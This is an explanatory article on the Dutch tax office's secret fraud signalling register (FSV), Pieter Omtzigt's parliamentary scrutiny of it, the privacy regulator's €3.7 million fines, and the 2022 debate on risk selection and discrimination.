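# Pieter Omtzigt and the Dutch tax office's secret fraud list (FSV)

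## What the fraud list was and how it worked, 2001 to 2020

The Fraude Signalering Voorziening (FSV), or "fraud signalling facility", was a register in which the Dutch Tax Administration (Belastingdienst) kept suspicions of tax and benefit fraud from 4 November 2013 until 27 February 2020. It listed about 270,000 people, most of whom did not know it. Journalists and politicians called it a blacklist, and the Dutch privacy regulator later ruled that it broke the law and fined the Tax Administration.

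Pieter Omtzigt was one of several members of parliament who repeatedly asked ministers about the list. When it came to light in 2020, he sat in the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, for the Christian Democrats (CDA). By then, he and Renske Leijten of the Socialist Party had already spent years working on the benefits scandal, another affair at the Tax Administration. Omtzigt left the CDA in 2021 and continued as an independent, founded New Social Contract in 2023, and left parliament in May 2025.

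The Netherlands pays allowances towards childcare, rent and health insurance, and until the end of 2020 a department of the Tax Administration handled them. In the benefits scandal, officials wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud and reclaimed large sums from them, which drove many families into debt. The government resigned over it in January 2021. The FSV is a separate affair that overlaps with the scandal. The State Secretaries of Finance (the junior ministers for taxes and benefits) told Farid Azarkan of the party DENK that 52 of the 310 people in CAF 11, a central case in the scandal, had been in the FSV (Tweede Kamer, *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer*, 2020). For the same anti-fraud team's other cases the figure was 2,284 out of 9,402, so most people in both groups were never in the FSV.

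### From a Rotterdam logbook to a national register

The FSV grew out of the Dagboek PIT ("PIT logbook"), a local tool that the Rotterdam tax office built at the start of the century. The exact date is unclear. *Belastingdienst Verwerkingen van persoonsgegevens in de Fraude Signalering Voorziening (FSV)* (2021), the Data Protection Authority (AP) report that gives the fullest account of the register, cites a manual that dates the logbook to 2002 and an internal assessment that dates the oldest data to 2001. When the AP counted the database entries itself, it found five from 2000.

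Other offices adopted the logbook, and it became in effect the national register for "system fraud", the Tax Administration's term for feeding false data into the system to obtain refunds. It held 1,296 entries at the end of 2005, 78,283 at the end of 2010 and 215,686 at the end of 2012. The software firm Capgemini then converted it into the FSV. One of the administrators who worked on the new version told the AP it was attractive because an official in Rotterdam could see that colleagues in Utrecht or Groningen had already come across the same person. He also said that nobody with knowledge of privacy law had taken part in the design.

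The old entries moved to the new system without much of the detail behind them. In the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2021), a set of written answers from the finance ministry, the State Secretary estimated that it was probably no longer possible to find out why 50 to 60% of the people listed had been added.

### What officials entered, and who could read it

The Tax Administration called each entry a signal. An official typed in a person's citizen service number, the tax year and the tax or benefit concerned, and could add up to 8,000 characters of free text and attach documents. If the number was already in the register, the screen showed how many times it appeared. This mattered because, according to an internal assessment from November 2019, one tip-off counted for nothing but two could be a reason to investigate.

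Hans Vijlbrief, then State Secretary, told parliament in the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021) that the FSV recorded whether a tax return might be wrong. This describes the largest part of the list, since 71% of the 542,284 signals the AP counted came from the screen for suspect returns and benefit applications. Another 9% were tips from neighbours, businesses or an anonymous crime line, and 12% belonged to special projects and a miscellaneous category.

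The remaining 8% were requests for information from other public bodies. When a municipality checking a welfare claim, or the agency that collects unpaid alimony, asked the Tax Administration about someone's finances, the request became an entry on that person. The register also held about 1,500 victims of fraud, some 1,800 people who were minors when officials listed them, and police files that included interviews with suspects and acquittals. Around 18,500 of the tax entries contained medical details in the free text. About 2,000 entries mentioned a nationality, too few for the AP to call the practice systematic. Vijlbrief later conceded that the name "fraud signalling facility" had been an unfortunate choice.

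Three directorates added entries to the register: Private Individuals, Small and Medium-sized Businesses, and Benefits. The first two entered practically every tip they received and as a rule did not record the outcome. Benefits entered only the tips its staff thought worth investigating, about one in ten, and recorded the outcome. Debt collectors, the fiscal investigation service and the directorate for large companies could also read the entries.

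On the first day, 160 staff had access to the FSV. By May 2019 there were more than 5,000 access permissions, but some people held several. The ministry said in its answers that 4,249 individuals had access, of whom 930 could add or change entries. The Tax Administration's *Uitleg van onderzoek naar gevolgen FSV-registratie*, an explanation for the people listed, puts the number at about 4,500. In May 2019 managers cut the group to about 1,000 (1,300 by another official count) by changing the register's internal web address and sending the new one only to those who needed it. The old permissions stayed in force. Staff could consult written instructions, but the State Secretary told the Tweede Kamer in 2022 that there was no training in how to use the FSV.

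### How many people were on it

The published totals differ because they count different things at different moments. On 27 February 2020, the day it switched the register off, the Tax Administration also deleted every signal from before 2014, just over half of the total. It kept a back-up, which is why the earlier figures survive. The State Secretaries gave the Tweede Kamer these numbers in July 2020:

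| | People | Legal entities | Total, including a few unidentifiable numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the clean-up | 244,273 | 85,350 | 329,629 |
| After the clean-up | 133,508 | 52,542 | 186,055 |

The first press reports gave a figure of 180,000 people. That is close to the total after the clean-up, including companies, so it probably covered only those still in the system, not everyone who had ever been in it. Later official statements give a figure of about 270,000 people. The ministry had by then explained that roughly 30,000 of the "legal entities" were entrepreneurs. Adding those to the 244,273 gives about 274,000, which is the most likely source of the later figure. None of these totals includes the relatives, childminders and informants whose names appear in entries about somebody else.

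### How officials picked out tax returns

Most entries started with a database query, a stored search command. Every income tax return went through an automated check, and queries flagged those with unusual features, such as high deductions for care costs, study costs, gifts or alimony. Analysts then reviewed the flagged returns by hand and decided which carried a higher risk of fraud. Those returns received the code 1043, which sent them to an Intensive Supervision team and could keep the taxpayer under closer scrutiny for several years.

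Until early 2018, staff also added these taxpayers to the FSV in bulk by uploading a spreadsheet. By default, the upload ticked the "fraud" box for everyone in it. An official told the AP that about 80% of the returns in this group did need a correction, and that colleagues had assumed nothing would be done with the tick. He accepted that an incorrect return is not the same as fraud. His directorate stopped the uploads because it did not use the entries.

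So people made choices twice, when writing the queries and when going through the results. For the second step, analysts had manuals that nobody had formally approved, and some of the guidance had nothing to do with tax. One passage, which members of parliament quoted to the government in a 2022 Tweede Kamer document, listed as possible fraud "nationalities" with a striking pattern of spending. Its example was high medicine costs claimed by taxpayers whose surname ends in "-ic", a common ending in the former Yugoslavia. Gifts to mosques were another marker, which Inge van Dijk (CDA) and Romke de Jong (D66) both raised in the debate of 13 September 2022, recorded in the Tweede Kamer's *Rapport Fraude Signalering Voorziening van de Belastingdienst*. Azarkan said in the same debate that even where a query used purely fiscal criteria, an official still looked through the list and decided who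 stayed on it.

These passages became public through PwC, a consultancy the Tax Administration had hired to find out how being listed had affected people. PwC ran one study for each of the three directorates. For each, it sampled 450 registrations from 2014 to 2019, traced by hand what had happened to the person, and generalised the results to everyone the directorate had listed: 114,978 people for Private Individuals, 55,071 for the business directorate and 9,084 for Benefits. It examined only the FSV's role and did not judge whether officials had treated anyone correctly. Because the listings of some 102,000 people often turned out to stem from the selection of returns, the Tax Administration commissioned a further study of the selection queries, PwC's *Onderzoek Query's aan de Poort*.

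PwC found references to nationality and an offender profile in the manuals but could not establish whether analysts had applied them. In a letter of 29 March 2022, the new State Secretary, Marnix van Rij, called the passages morally reprehensible and said the Tax Administration could produce no documents to confirm or refute their use (Tweede Kamer, 2022). Without such records, no causal link between the manuals and any individual decision has been proven. This does not clear the Tax Administration, because nobody has shown that analysts ignored the guidance either.

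Official accounts have been inconsistent about the use of personal traits such as nationality. Van Rij later told the Tweede Kamer that the old rules for gifts and care costs had tied fraud risk partly to traits such as nationality and age. In its explanation to the people listed, the Tax Administration goes beyond describing the rules and says that selection by origin or religious belief did happen in some cases. The 2020 manual no longer referred to nationality. The Tax Administration withdrew it anyway, mainly for its unprofessional language, and halted the selection process in October 2020, according to answers in the Tweede Kamer.

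The FSV was a register that people filled in and read. It did not learn from data or calculate scores. The benefits department used a separate, self-learning risk-classification model to score childcare benefit applications and decide which of them staff should check. Officials used FSV data to fill that model initially in 2013, and an FSV listing also counted as a risk indicator in three models for VAT returns.

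### One entry, from tip to refusal

The following case is hypothetical, but each step follows a practice that the AP or the Tax Administration has described.

In 2015 a man rings the Tax Administration to report that his neighbour cleans houses for cash. An official at Private Individuals enters the tip, which he can do without believing it. An official of the business directorate, which worked the same way, told the AP that staff thought nine out of ten such tips were untrue and registered only that they had come in. A colleague then has doubts about the neighbour's tax return, decides on extra supervision and ticks a box labelled "1x1", meant to mark possible fraud. She receives a letter saying that she may have undeclared income from side jobs. It mentions neither the tip nor the FSV. She sends in her bank statements, and the official finds nothing wrong and closes the file.

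Somebody should have corrected the register at this point. The FSV had fields for the result of an inquiry, but her directorate hardly used them, so the suspicion stayed unchanged. Users could not really delete the entry either. Senior users could hide a signal, which they did about 4,000 times in nearly seven years, mostly for duplicates and incomplete entries.

In 2018 the woman has to repay part of her rent allowance and asks to do so in instalments. A debt collector looks her up, takes the 1x1 tick to mean proven fraud, and refuses. The Tax Administration admits that some of its collectors made this mistake. She cannot formally object to the listing, because Dutch law does not allow objections to a mere registration. The GDPR, the European privacy regulation, gives her the right to see and correct her data, but she would have to know that there was something to ask for. Even if she asked,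 according to the internal assessment of 2019, the reply would have left out what the FSV held on her.

### What a listing could do to someone

Some people were refused payment in instalments. Others could not get into an amicable debt settlement, in which creditors agree to write off part of what a person owes. Some stayed under intensive supervision for longer than the six-year maximum, or lost a benefit without further inquiry. The Tax Administration sometimes refused to issue entrepreneurs a VAT number. The AP also counted stigma as a harm, partly because counter staff could see that a person was in the FSV but not why. Staff could not have told a victim of identity theft from a convicted fraudster.

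It is much harder to say how often a listing caused such things. The ministry told the Tweede Kamer in December 2021 that 105,000 of the people listed, about 39%, had to repay a benefit for the same tax year as their listing. The average among all benefit applicants was 31% for 2012 and 20% for 2018. But repayments are routine in the Dutch system, and someone with an error in a return was more likely both to be listed and to owe money back, so the gap alone proves little about whether being listed led to repayments.

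The Tax Administration has since run everyone on the list through a series of automated decision rules, and concludes that the listing had no consequences for the largest group. That conclusion depends heavily on one rule. If an official corrected someone's income tax return and there is a written report of how he handled it, the Tax Administration treats the correction as unrelated to the FSV. Such a report may well show that the correction followed procedure, but it is much weaker evidence of why the official was given that return out of all those a query had flagged. For returns with gifts or care costs, the Tax Administration does check separately for code 1043, which is the only part of its test that takes the manuals into account.

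## Disclosure, shutdown and the fine, 2020 to 2022

More than a year before the public heard of the FSV, the Tax Administration had concluded internally that the register conflicted with privacy law. A quick scan in April 2018 found problems with its security, retention periods and purposes. The directorate for small and medium-sized businesses, the heaviest user, then led a data protection impact assessment, which the GDPR requires for high-risk processing. It had a draft on 21 January 2019. According to the official chronology, *Tijdlijn Fraude Signalering Voorziening (FSV)*, staff decided that June that the draft was already out of date and should have examined the work process instead of the software. The directorate's managers adopted a revised version on 26 November 2019 and decided to replace the FSV, which stayed in use in the meantime.

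On 21 March 2019, while the draft assessment was circulating within the Tax Administration, Menno Snel, Vijlbrief's predecessor as State Secretary, told parliament that there was no blacklist, had never been one and never would be. He gave Azarkan the same reply to a question of 19 July. Azarkan read out both denials in a committee meeting a year later, recorded in the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een algemeen overleg* (2020), and Leijten pointed out that the draft assessment predated both. Snel may not have known about the assessment, since the chronology mentions no minister among the people who received it before February 2020.

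### February 2020

The two news organisations that exposed the list were RTL Nieuws, a television news service, and the newspaper Trouw. Their questions set off the following events:

- **10 February.** RTL, also on behalf of Trouw, asked the Ministry of Finance's press office how the Tax Administration used the FSV.
- **18 February.** Officials submitted draft answers to the two State Secretaries, Vijlbrief and Alexandra van Huffelen, who was responsible for benefits and customs. Both had further questions.
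- **20 February.** The State Secretaries learned of the impact assessment. The press office passed it to the Tax Administration's privacy officer and its head of information security, and the ministry's data protection officer received a copy for information. That evening the head of information security advised the director who owned the FSV to stop using it.
- **21 February.** The ministry answered the journalists and gave them the assessment.
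- **26 February.** The privacy officer formally asked the data protection officer for urgent advice. He replied the same day that the processing should stop.
- **27 February.** The deletion of old signals finished, and the director had the FSV switched off.
- **28 and 29 February.** RTL published its story, followed by Trouw.
- **2 March.** The ministry informed parliament about the shutdown and released the assessment, including a passage it had previously blacked out. The Tax Administration informed the AP.

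The Tax Administration's privacy staff received the assessment from the press office three months after managers had adopted it. Once someone asked the data protection officer for advice, he gave it in less than a day.

The director had ordered the deletion in August 2019 to comply with the rules on archiving, although its timing, on the 27th, looks suspicious next to these dates. He sent a reminder on 20 February that it now had priority. The deletion did not keep the old signals from the AP, which later obtained a copy of the back-up.

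The State Secretaries also sent parliament a letter on 27 February about the state of the Tax Administration, with an audit report on its compliance with the GDPR. Leijten complained that the letter did not mention the FSV. She asked whether they had known and kept quiet, or had not known although journalists already did, and said she found both equally bad. They had known about the register for nine days when they sent the letter. Henk Nijboer of the Labour Party could not understand how parliament had received, two days before the news of the blacklist, an analysis saying that things were moving in the right direction.

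Readers learned from the two stories that the tax office had kept a secret register for almost twenty years, counting the Rotterdam logbook. According to a summary by the tax publisher Nextens, some of the information was unreliable or impossible to check, and the people listed could not defend themselves.

### Omtzigt's eighteen questions

Omtzigt submitted his written questions on 4 March, and *Vragen van het lid Omtzigt (CDA)* (2020) contains them with the State Secretaries' answers. He presented them as a supplement to the questions Leijten had submitted the same day, in *Vragen van het lid Leijten (SP)* (2020). She too had asked when the ministers found out. Omtzigt concentrated on whether the Tax Administration had followed GDPR procedures.

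Omtzigt asked for answers within two weeks but waited four months. The Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretarissen van Financiën* (2020), dated 19 March, linked his written questions to a longer letter about the FSV, which the State Secretaries had promised by 24 April. They sent that letter on 28 April but didn't answer the questions until 10 July, the day the ministry also received a study of the register by the consultancy KPMG.

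The State Secretaries replied that press questions had alerted them to both the FSV and the assessment on 18 February. According to the chronology, they learned of the assessment two days later. They said the data protection officer had heard on 20 and 26 February. Omtzigt had quoted article 35 of the GDPR, which requires an organisation to seek this officer's advice when it carries out an assessment. Asked if they knew the rule, the State Secretaries said only "yes". By their own dates, the Tax Administration had asked for the advice 13 months after the first draft of the assessment.

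Omtzigt quoted the assessment's general conclusion that the FSV no longer fitted the principles of article 5 and that there were one or more problems under each of the ten. Article 5 contains the basic rules for personal data. An organisation needs a lawful ground and must treat people fairly and openly. It may collect data only for a defined purpose, and no more than it needs. It must keep the data accurate, secure and confidential, delete them in time, and be able to show that it complies. Lawyers usually count seven principles, but splitting the combined ones gives ten.

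He then asked whether the State Secretaries agreed that the risk was high. Without answering yes or no, they said the assessors had looked at the application and only touched on the processing itself, and that the conclusion had been enough to switch the FSV off.

Whether the regulator, the AP, knew about the FSV mattered because article 36 requires an organisation to consult it before processing starts if an assessment shows a high risk that the organisation has not reduced. The Tax Administration had informed the AP on 2 March, after the publications and two days before Omtzigt submitted his questions, so his questions cannot have prompted this. The State Secretaries said it did so because the FSV had been in use without enough of the necessary safeguards. That comes close to conceding the high risk they had avoided confirming two answers earlier. Omtzigt also asked whether the Tax Administration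 had ever reported the outcome of an assessment to the AP before. They described the legal duty and returned to the FSV, without naming an earlier case.

He then asked how they would feel if a taxpayer treated the Tax Administration the way it treated the AP. They denied that the Tax Administration failed to take the regulator seriously, but acknowledged that it too had to obey the law and had not done so in this case.

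Omtzigt asked how people could see their entry, and the State Secretaries referred him to an accompanying letter on requests for access. He also asked whether they would inform people without waiting for a request. The commitment to tell everyone on the list came on 27 January 2021, after a motion by Lilian Marijnissen, then leader of the Socialist Party.

**Whether the data had moved elsewhere.** The answer was that no other system had taken over the FSV's data and no automatic link existed. Staff might have copied information by hand, which nobody could trace. The AP later found that staff had regularly exported signals to separate files so that colleagues without FSV access could search them, and that the Tax Administration did not know what happened to the data afterwards.

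### What he argued in committee

At the committee meeting on 4 March, Omtzigt listed seven areas from a single week's news, including the blacklist, in which he said the Tax Administration had broken the law. He asked how such an organisation could demand compliance from everyone else. He also read out a message from someone who had struggled with the tax office for years and felt like a crumpled tin can that would never be straight again.

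His main question about the FSV was how 5,000 employees could use a register while parliament, the National Ombudsman and the AP could not get information about it. The number was out of date, since managers had cut access in May 2019. He also said, correctly, that the auditors had written their report on the GDPR without knowing the assessment. The State Secretaries confirmed in July that the auditors had seen documents mentioning the FSV but had received the assessment only in early March.

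Omtzigt wanted the individuals responsible to face consequences. He argued that ordinary staff risked dismissal or lost pay over small mistakes, while nobody had been punished for a list of 180,000 people. He and Leijten pressed for an investigation into possible criminal offences by officials. Omtzigt thought another study of the organisation's culture would change nothing unless whoever had shelved the assessment was held to account. He added that 95% of the employees were doing their best.

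Members debated the subject again on 1 February 2021, as recorded in the Tweede Kamer's *Fraudeopsporing en gebruik van tweede nationaliteit door de Belastingdienst* (2021). Omtzigt, attending for the CDA, asked the chair for more opportunities to interrupt the State Secretaries. To show how badly access worked, Leijten described a man who had asked on 14 August whether he was in the FSV. Nearly six months later, at one minute to midnight on a Friday, he received an unsigned letter saying that the Tax Administration had not yet managed to find out. Bart Snels of the green party GroenLinks asked which other organisations had received the list. Steven van Weyenberg (D66) asked what the State Secretaries had done to make sure their answers to parliament were correct.

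### The regulator's findings and the six fines

The AP announced its investigation in early March 2020 in response to the press reports. It interviewed users, watched a demonstration of the FSV and requested written information about 25 times. It published its report on 29 October 2021. Computable, a trade publication, reported that Aleid Wolfsen, the AP's chair, said the Tax Administration obviously had to tackle fraud, but that this way of recording and using suspicions was absolutely not allowed and had harmed innocent people.

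The AP's most fundamental finding was that the register had no legal basis. The Tax Administration had argued that it was legally obliged to process the data, but the AP found that no law required it to record suspicions or other bodies' requests for information in this way. The Tax Administration also argued that the FSV served a public task. Tax law allows inspectors to collect personal data in specific cases, but the AP considered it too imprecise to support a separate, permanent and very large collection shared across directorates. It also found the FSV unnecessary for that task, because the intrusion was out of proportion to a purpose nobody had properly defined, and the Tax Administration could have worked without the register or with a more limited one.

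On 7 April 2022 the AP imposed fines of €3.7 million on the Minister of Finance, who is legally responsible for the Tax Administration's data. It made the decision public on 12 April, the date under which some overviews list the fine, such as Holla's *Tijdlijn 5 jaar AVG* (2023). The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2022) divides the total among six violations, some of which overlap with what Omtzigt had raised two years earlier:

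| Violation | Fine | What the AP found | What Omtzigt raised in March 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No legal basis | €1,000,000 | No sufficiently precise law, and no necessity | Nothing specific |
| No defined purpose | €750,000 | Nobody had specified in advance what the register was for | Nothing specific |
| Inaccurate data | €750,000 | Unproven suspicions stayed in place, even after an inquiry had cleared someone | How to record signals properly in future |
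| Kept too long | €250,000 | Signals stayed beyond their retention period | How many people were listed before the clean-up |
| Poor security | €500,000 | Weak control of access, and inadequate logging of what users did | The 5,000 users and the lack of logging |
| Data protection officer consulted too late | €450,000 | More than a year passed before anyone asked for his advice | When he knew and when he received the assessment |

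The match is closest in the last two rows. In committee, Omtzigt had estimated the fine for bypassing the data protection officer at a few hundred thousand euros. But the conclusion he quoted in his written questions came from the internal assessment, which had identified problems under all the principles of article 5 before he asked anything, and the AP could find the same faults in the database without his help.

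The AP never ruled on one of Omtzigt's central points, that the tax office had failed to consult the regulator under article 36. It limited this part of its investigation to the role of the data protection officer, so none of the six fines is for that failure. The English summary on the European Data Protection Board's website, *Tax Administration fined for fraud 'black list'* (2022), is slightly misleading. It mentions the officer's late involvement "in the creation of the list", but the violation concerned the data protection impact assessment, years after the FSV had started.

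The AP calculated each amount from its published policy rules. Violations of article 5 normally carry a basic fine of €525,000, within a range of €300,000 to €750,000. The AP put the missing legal basis in a higher category, with a basic fine of €725,000, because the effects were serious and the Tax Administration had broken privacy rules before. It then added €155,000 for the nature, gravity and duration of the violation, €90,000 for negligence and €30,000 for the sensitive types of data. The fines for purpose, accuracy and security were at the top of the normal range. The fine for keeping data too long would also have been €750,000, but the AP reduced it by €500,000 because this violation was closely connected to the missing legal basis.

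The AP gave heavy weight to negligence because the Tax Administration had not intervened immediately after its own conclusion of January 2019. It also took into account that citizens depend on the Tax Administration and do not deal with it as equals. Computable's *AP legt fiscus recordboete op voor zwarte lijst* (2022) called the total fine a record, though it was less than a fifth of the €20 million the law allowed for the most serious violation.

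The AP had already fined the same minister on 25 November 2021, in the benefits scandal, because Tax Administration officials had for years unlawfully processed the nationality, including dual nationality, of childcare benefit applicants. That decision did not concern the FSV, and its fines are not part of the €3.7 million, but the AP counted the case among the earlier breaches when it set the new amount.

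### One part of the state paying another

In March 2020, Omtzigt had already called such a fine *vestzak-broekzak*, a Dutch expression for moving money from one of your own pockets to another. CDA MP Inge van Dijk raised the same issue in May 2022, asking in *Vragen van het lid Inge van Dijk (CDA)* (2022) whether the fine would come out of the Ministry of Finance's own budget.

The objection is strong as far as money is concerned. A fine makes a company poorer, but it does not make the state as a whole poorer, and no official pays anything personally. The fine also came to only about €14 for each person on the list. None of it went to them, and the ministry was still working on a separate compensation scheme.

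A fine can still matter as a formal judgment that goes on an organisation's record. The AP took the Tax Administration's record into account when it raised the fines for the missing legal basis and for poor security. But a ruling may not be enough to change an organisation. In July 2018 the AP had found inadequate logging and access control in the Tax Administration's data analysis department, and the FSV had the same faults until it closed. According to the AP's *Herbeoordeling privacyorganisatie van de Belastingdienst* (2026), the Tax Administration was still under intensified supervision four years after the fine.

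### The government's response

The ministry had acknowledged all the violations in January 2022, before the AP decided on the fines. In his letter to the Tweede Kamer of 12 April, Van Rij called the fines painful but understandable and said he would pay them without contesting them. He agreed that the Tax Administration should never have used the FSV in this way. He pointed to an improvement programme running since 2020 and to a new procedure for handling signals, with a temporary replacement system, the TSV. The AP later rejected the TSV. The ministry was also preparing a law to give the Tax Administration's data processing a firmer basis.

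The AP had described the Tax Administration's methods as discriminatory in some cases, citing the instructions on nationality, mosques and surnames. In his letter, Van Rij repeated this judgment and attributed it to the AP, but did not call the methods racist. In May 2022 the government acknowledged that there had been institutional racism at the Tax Administration. The term refers to rules and routines that disadvantage people of a particular origin, whether or not officials intend it. The government could therefore acknowledge institutional racism even though PwC had been unable to establish whom analysts had selected because of the instructions.

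## What Omtzigt argued in the debate of September 2022

On the evening of 13 September 2022, about three months after the government had acknowledged institutional racism, the Tweede Kamer held a plenary debate on the FSV. Omtzigt had requested it and spoke first. He called the affair a low point for the Dutch rule of law. According to the Tweede Kamer record, he made much of his case only after his opening speech, in exchanges with Folkert Idsinga of the liberal VVD and with Van Rij.

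### A secret label with real consequences

Omtzigt's basic complaint was about legal protection, since people who do not know they are on a list cannot contest its consequences. The Tax Administration sometimes passed the information to a municipality or to the UWV, the agency that pays unemployment benefits, and did not tell the people concerned about that either. Omtzigt said that thousands of people had lived on the margins for years as a result, and that they would now have to prove the harm done to them without seeing their own files.

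Part of Omtzigt's speech was out of date. He said that the hundreds of thousands of people on the list had still not heard that they were on it, and that nobody had apologised. Van Rij had already reported in the Belastingdienst's *Antwoorden TK vragen over vormgeving tegemoetkoming FSV* (2022), sent on 31 August, that 220,000 people knew they were listed and that he would apologise to them again. Many of them still did not know why they were listed, as Suzanne Kröger of GroenLinks pointed out.

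Van Rij replied that the list had also contained real fraudsters. Among the 220,000 people for whom he saw no grounds for compensation, 114,000 had filed returns that inspectors rightly corrected. His reply is relevant to how much harm the register did, but it does not answer the complaint about secrecy. His own letter stated that the Tax Administration considers everyone innocent until they are convicted or fined for a deliberate or grossly negligent offence. The letter also cited Supreme Court case law under which even a justified correction can lapse, in specific circumstances, if officials selected the return in a discriminatory way.

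### Tips and nationality

Omtzigt told Idsinga that the Tax Administration could supervise taxpayers without branding people fraudsters after noting that somebody had called the anonymous crime line about them. He said it also did not need to record a second nationality and order extra checks because of it.

Idsinga agreed that origin and skin colour have no place in tax supervision, but he resisted a general ban on using nationality, because an inspector may need it to check whether someone qualifies for a scheme for temporary workers from abroad. Van Rij said that 63 tax rules lawfully allow a distinction by nationality. These are weak objections to what Omtzigt had said, because nationality in Idsinga's example helps to decide who is entitled to a scheme, whereas the manuals had used it to guess who was cheating. When Azarkan pressed him on this difference, Idsinga said he could not think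 of any tax rule in which someone's ancestry decided the outcome.

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens classed anonymous tips as "soft" information in its *Advies omgaan met signalen en meldingen over vermoedens van niet-naleving* (2026), but accepted that the Tax Administration may in principle process tips that it needs to levy the right amount of tax. It recommended that one central point assess every tip on arrival and immediately erase those that are plainly unreliable. This advice supports Omtzigt's criticism of a register that kept unverified tips for years, but not a ban on inquiries based on tips, though it is not clear that he wanted one.

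### Choosing among 12 million returns

Idsinga asked how Omtzigt would check some 12 million income tax returns a year. Omtzigt answered that the Netherlands had managed this for centuries. He said a trained inspector checks whether the figures are right, and looks into a deduction that seems too high, without keeping a secret list. He added that there should be special teams, and extra supervision where there are indications of fraud.

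So Omtzigt accepted risk selection, such as picking out a return because of an unusually high deduction. He objected to hiding the suspicion from the person concerned and to using traits that have nothing to do with tax. Idsinga concluded that he and Omtzigt agreed, which was true on these points.

Omtzigt's answer did little to address scale, however. Inspectors cannot read 12 million returns, so something has to find the high deductions for them. The Tax Administration's queries already did this on fiscal grounds, and the passages about surnames and nationality applied only when analysts reviewed the results. The problem arose where people used their own judgement, which Omtzigt's answer also relied on. An experienced inspector is a safeguard only if the written criteria are sound and somebody checks that inspectors follow them.

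Henk Nijboer of the Labour Party wanted some random checks, because a random sample does not discriminate. He also wanted to keep risk selection, since without it the Tax Administration would miss the areas where people and companies evade the most. He asked what Van Rij would do if the data showed that a lot was going wrong with a particular tax scheme, and admitted that he had no easy answer himself. Romke de Jong also asked about random selection, but Van Rij did not respond to that. The two methods can complement each other, because a random sample shows how common errors are in different groups, which makes it possible to check whether a risk profile targets one group more than its errors justify.

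Omtzigt's standard of "fiscal facts" also leaves room for indirect discrimination, where a seemingly neutral criterion mainly affects a protected group without sufficient justification. Tax data contain many criteria that could have this effect. A gift to a mosque, for example, is a deduction on a tax return. De Jong mentioned an algorithm that linked people's age to their citizen service number, which reveals how long someone has been registered in the Netherlands without anyone looking up their nationality. Nine months earlier, in the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een commissiedebat* (2021), Inge van Dijk had listed low income, heavy use of childcare, above-average care costs and gifts to charity as features that made people look risky. Her list seems to mix the FSV with the separate model for benefits, but it illustrates the difficulty. An inspector can have a good fiscal reason to check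 gifts or care costs and still end up checking mostly Muslims or people with a chronic illness. Omtzigt did not say how he would tell justified checks from discriminatory ones. Idsinga came closer to an answer with his condition that officials test criteria in advance and can explain them afterwards, but he did not say what the test should be.

### Risk profiles that outsiders cannot check

Van Rij had written in August that risk selection would remain necessary, and that the Tax Administration could use risk profiles to distinguish between groups of citizens and decide where to supervise more closely. He acknowledged that this creates a risk of discrimination, but added that a distinction is not discriminatory if there is a justification for it. Omtzigt complained that Van Rij had mentioned this only in passing. He argued that parliament cannot check the profiles for discrimination as long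 as they are secret, and asked how Van Rij would make them verifiable and who would supervise them.

The ministry keeps the criteria secret because taxpayers who know them could adapt their returns to avoid a check. This is a good reason not to publish a profile that is in use, but a much weaker one for withholding it from an independent supervisor or refusing to tell someone years later why officials picked his return. According to the letter, people who suspect discriminatory selection can raise it when they object to a tax assessment, within the usual deadlines. But without the criteria, they would have little to base an objection on.

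In the debate, Van Rij pointed to internal safeguards. He said the Tax Administration had adopted a decision tree from the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights as its instruction for risk profiles, and now required two people to look at a decision. He added in his letter that since February 2021 there had been new instructions for each query, which did not link risk to traits such as origin, name, religion, health, age or postcode. These safeguards improve on the old manuals, but they still leave the Tax Administration checking itself, and Omtzigt had asked about outside control.

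He came back to this in his second speech, saying that there was supposed to be a supervisor for AI and similar systems and asking how that would work in practice. Van Rij did not answer this in his closing reply, which covered data sharing, the position of businesses and the motions. On 31 October, Omtzigt sent the government written questions about the steering group for joint inspection teams and a series of unfulfilled privacy commitments. In their title, he again complained that nobody had set up supervision. Van Rij later replied to the questions.

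### Manuals that nobody approved

When Nijboer asked how things could have gone so far, Van Rij cited a Rotterdam spreadsheet that had got out of hand, a lack of safeguards, and a culture in which this was possible. Omtzigt objected that nobody in this story ever does anything, and compared it to a haunted house where lists simply appear. But somebody had written the line about surnames ending in "-ić", he argued, and somebody had started using the manual. He said he had now come across this in ten different Tax Administration files. He added that a taxpayer is responsible for everything in a return, and would never get away with saying he had no idea how it got there.

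Van Rij corrected him on two points. The Tax Administration did know who had written the manuals and had spoken to everyone involved who still worked there. Analysts handled only the returns that the queries flagged, so the manuals had not determined the treatment of all 12 million returns, contrary to what Omtzigt had implied.

Van Rij conceded almost everything on the main point, whether managers had approved the manuals. His letter described the manuals as informal instructions that employees had drawn up themselves, and said it had long been unclear who was responsible for the process. The Tax Administration had searched again and could not establish that any manager had approved them. Van Rij called this failing leadership, since managers should have known what was happening under their supervision. Omtzigt also asked why the senior tax specialists had not intervened, but got no answer.

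Mahir Alkaya of the Socialist Party said that failure implies good intentions. He feared instead that the leadership had wanted this and had made sure that nothing about its intentions could be found. Van Rij said he had seen no indication of that. Without records of who decided what, neither of them could prove his point, which is a strong argument for the request Omtzigt made next.

The Tax Administration kept the minutes of its management teams for five years and then destroyed them. Omtzigt asked for them to be kept for at least ten years, and preferably twenty. Van Rij first promised in general terms to document decisions better, but agreed to the longer period when Omtzigt repeated the question. By then, the Tax Administration could already have destroyed any minutes from before September 2017, a period that covers much of the FSV's history. Van Rij also promised that the FSV records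 themselves would remain in a digital vault.

Omtzigt ended by wondering whether it was wise that the Tax Administration, which had made the mistakes, was now also investigating them, correcting them and running the contact point for people who had suffered from them. He did not propose an alternative that evening.

### The replacement system

The debate also dealt with the successor to the FSV, the Tijdelijke Signalenvoorziening (TSV), or "temporary signalling facility". The Tax Administration had built it to process reports of possible tax evasion from citizens, companies and public bodies. It was meant to work as follows:

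1. An official registers the report and determines whether the Tax Administration has the authority to deal with it.
2. The official identifies the person or company concerned and the directorate that should handle the signal, and an authorised colleague approves these choices.
3. If the matter belongs elsewhere, the signal goes to another department or, where the law permits, another public body.
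4. Otherwise, an employee of the responsible directorate assesses whether there may be a tax shortfall and proposes what to do.
5. After a further approval, the signal goes to the inspectors, and the TSV stores the outcome of the assessment.

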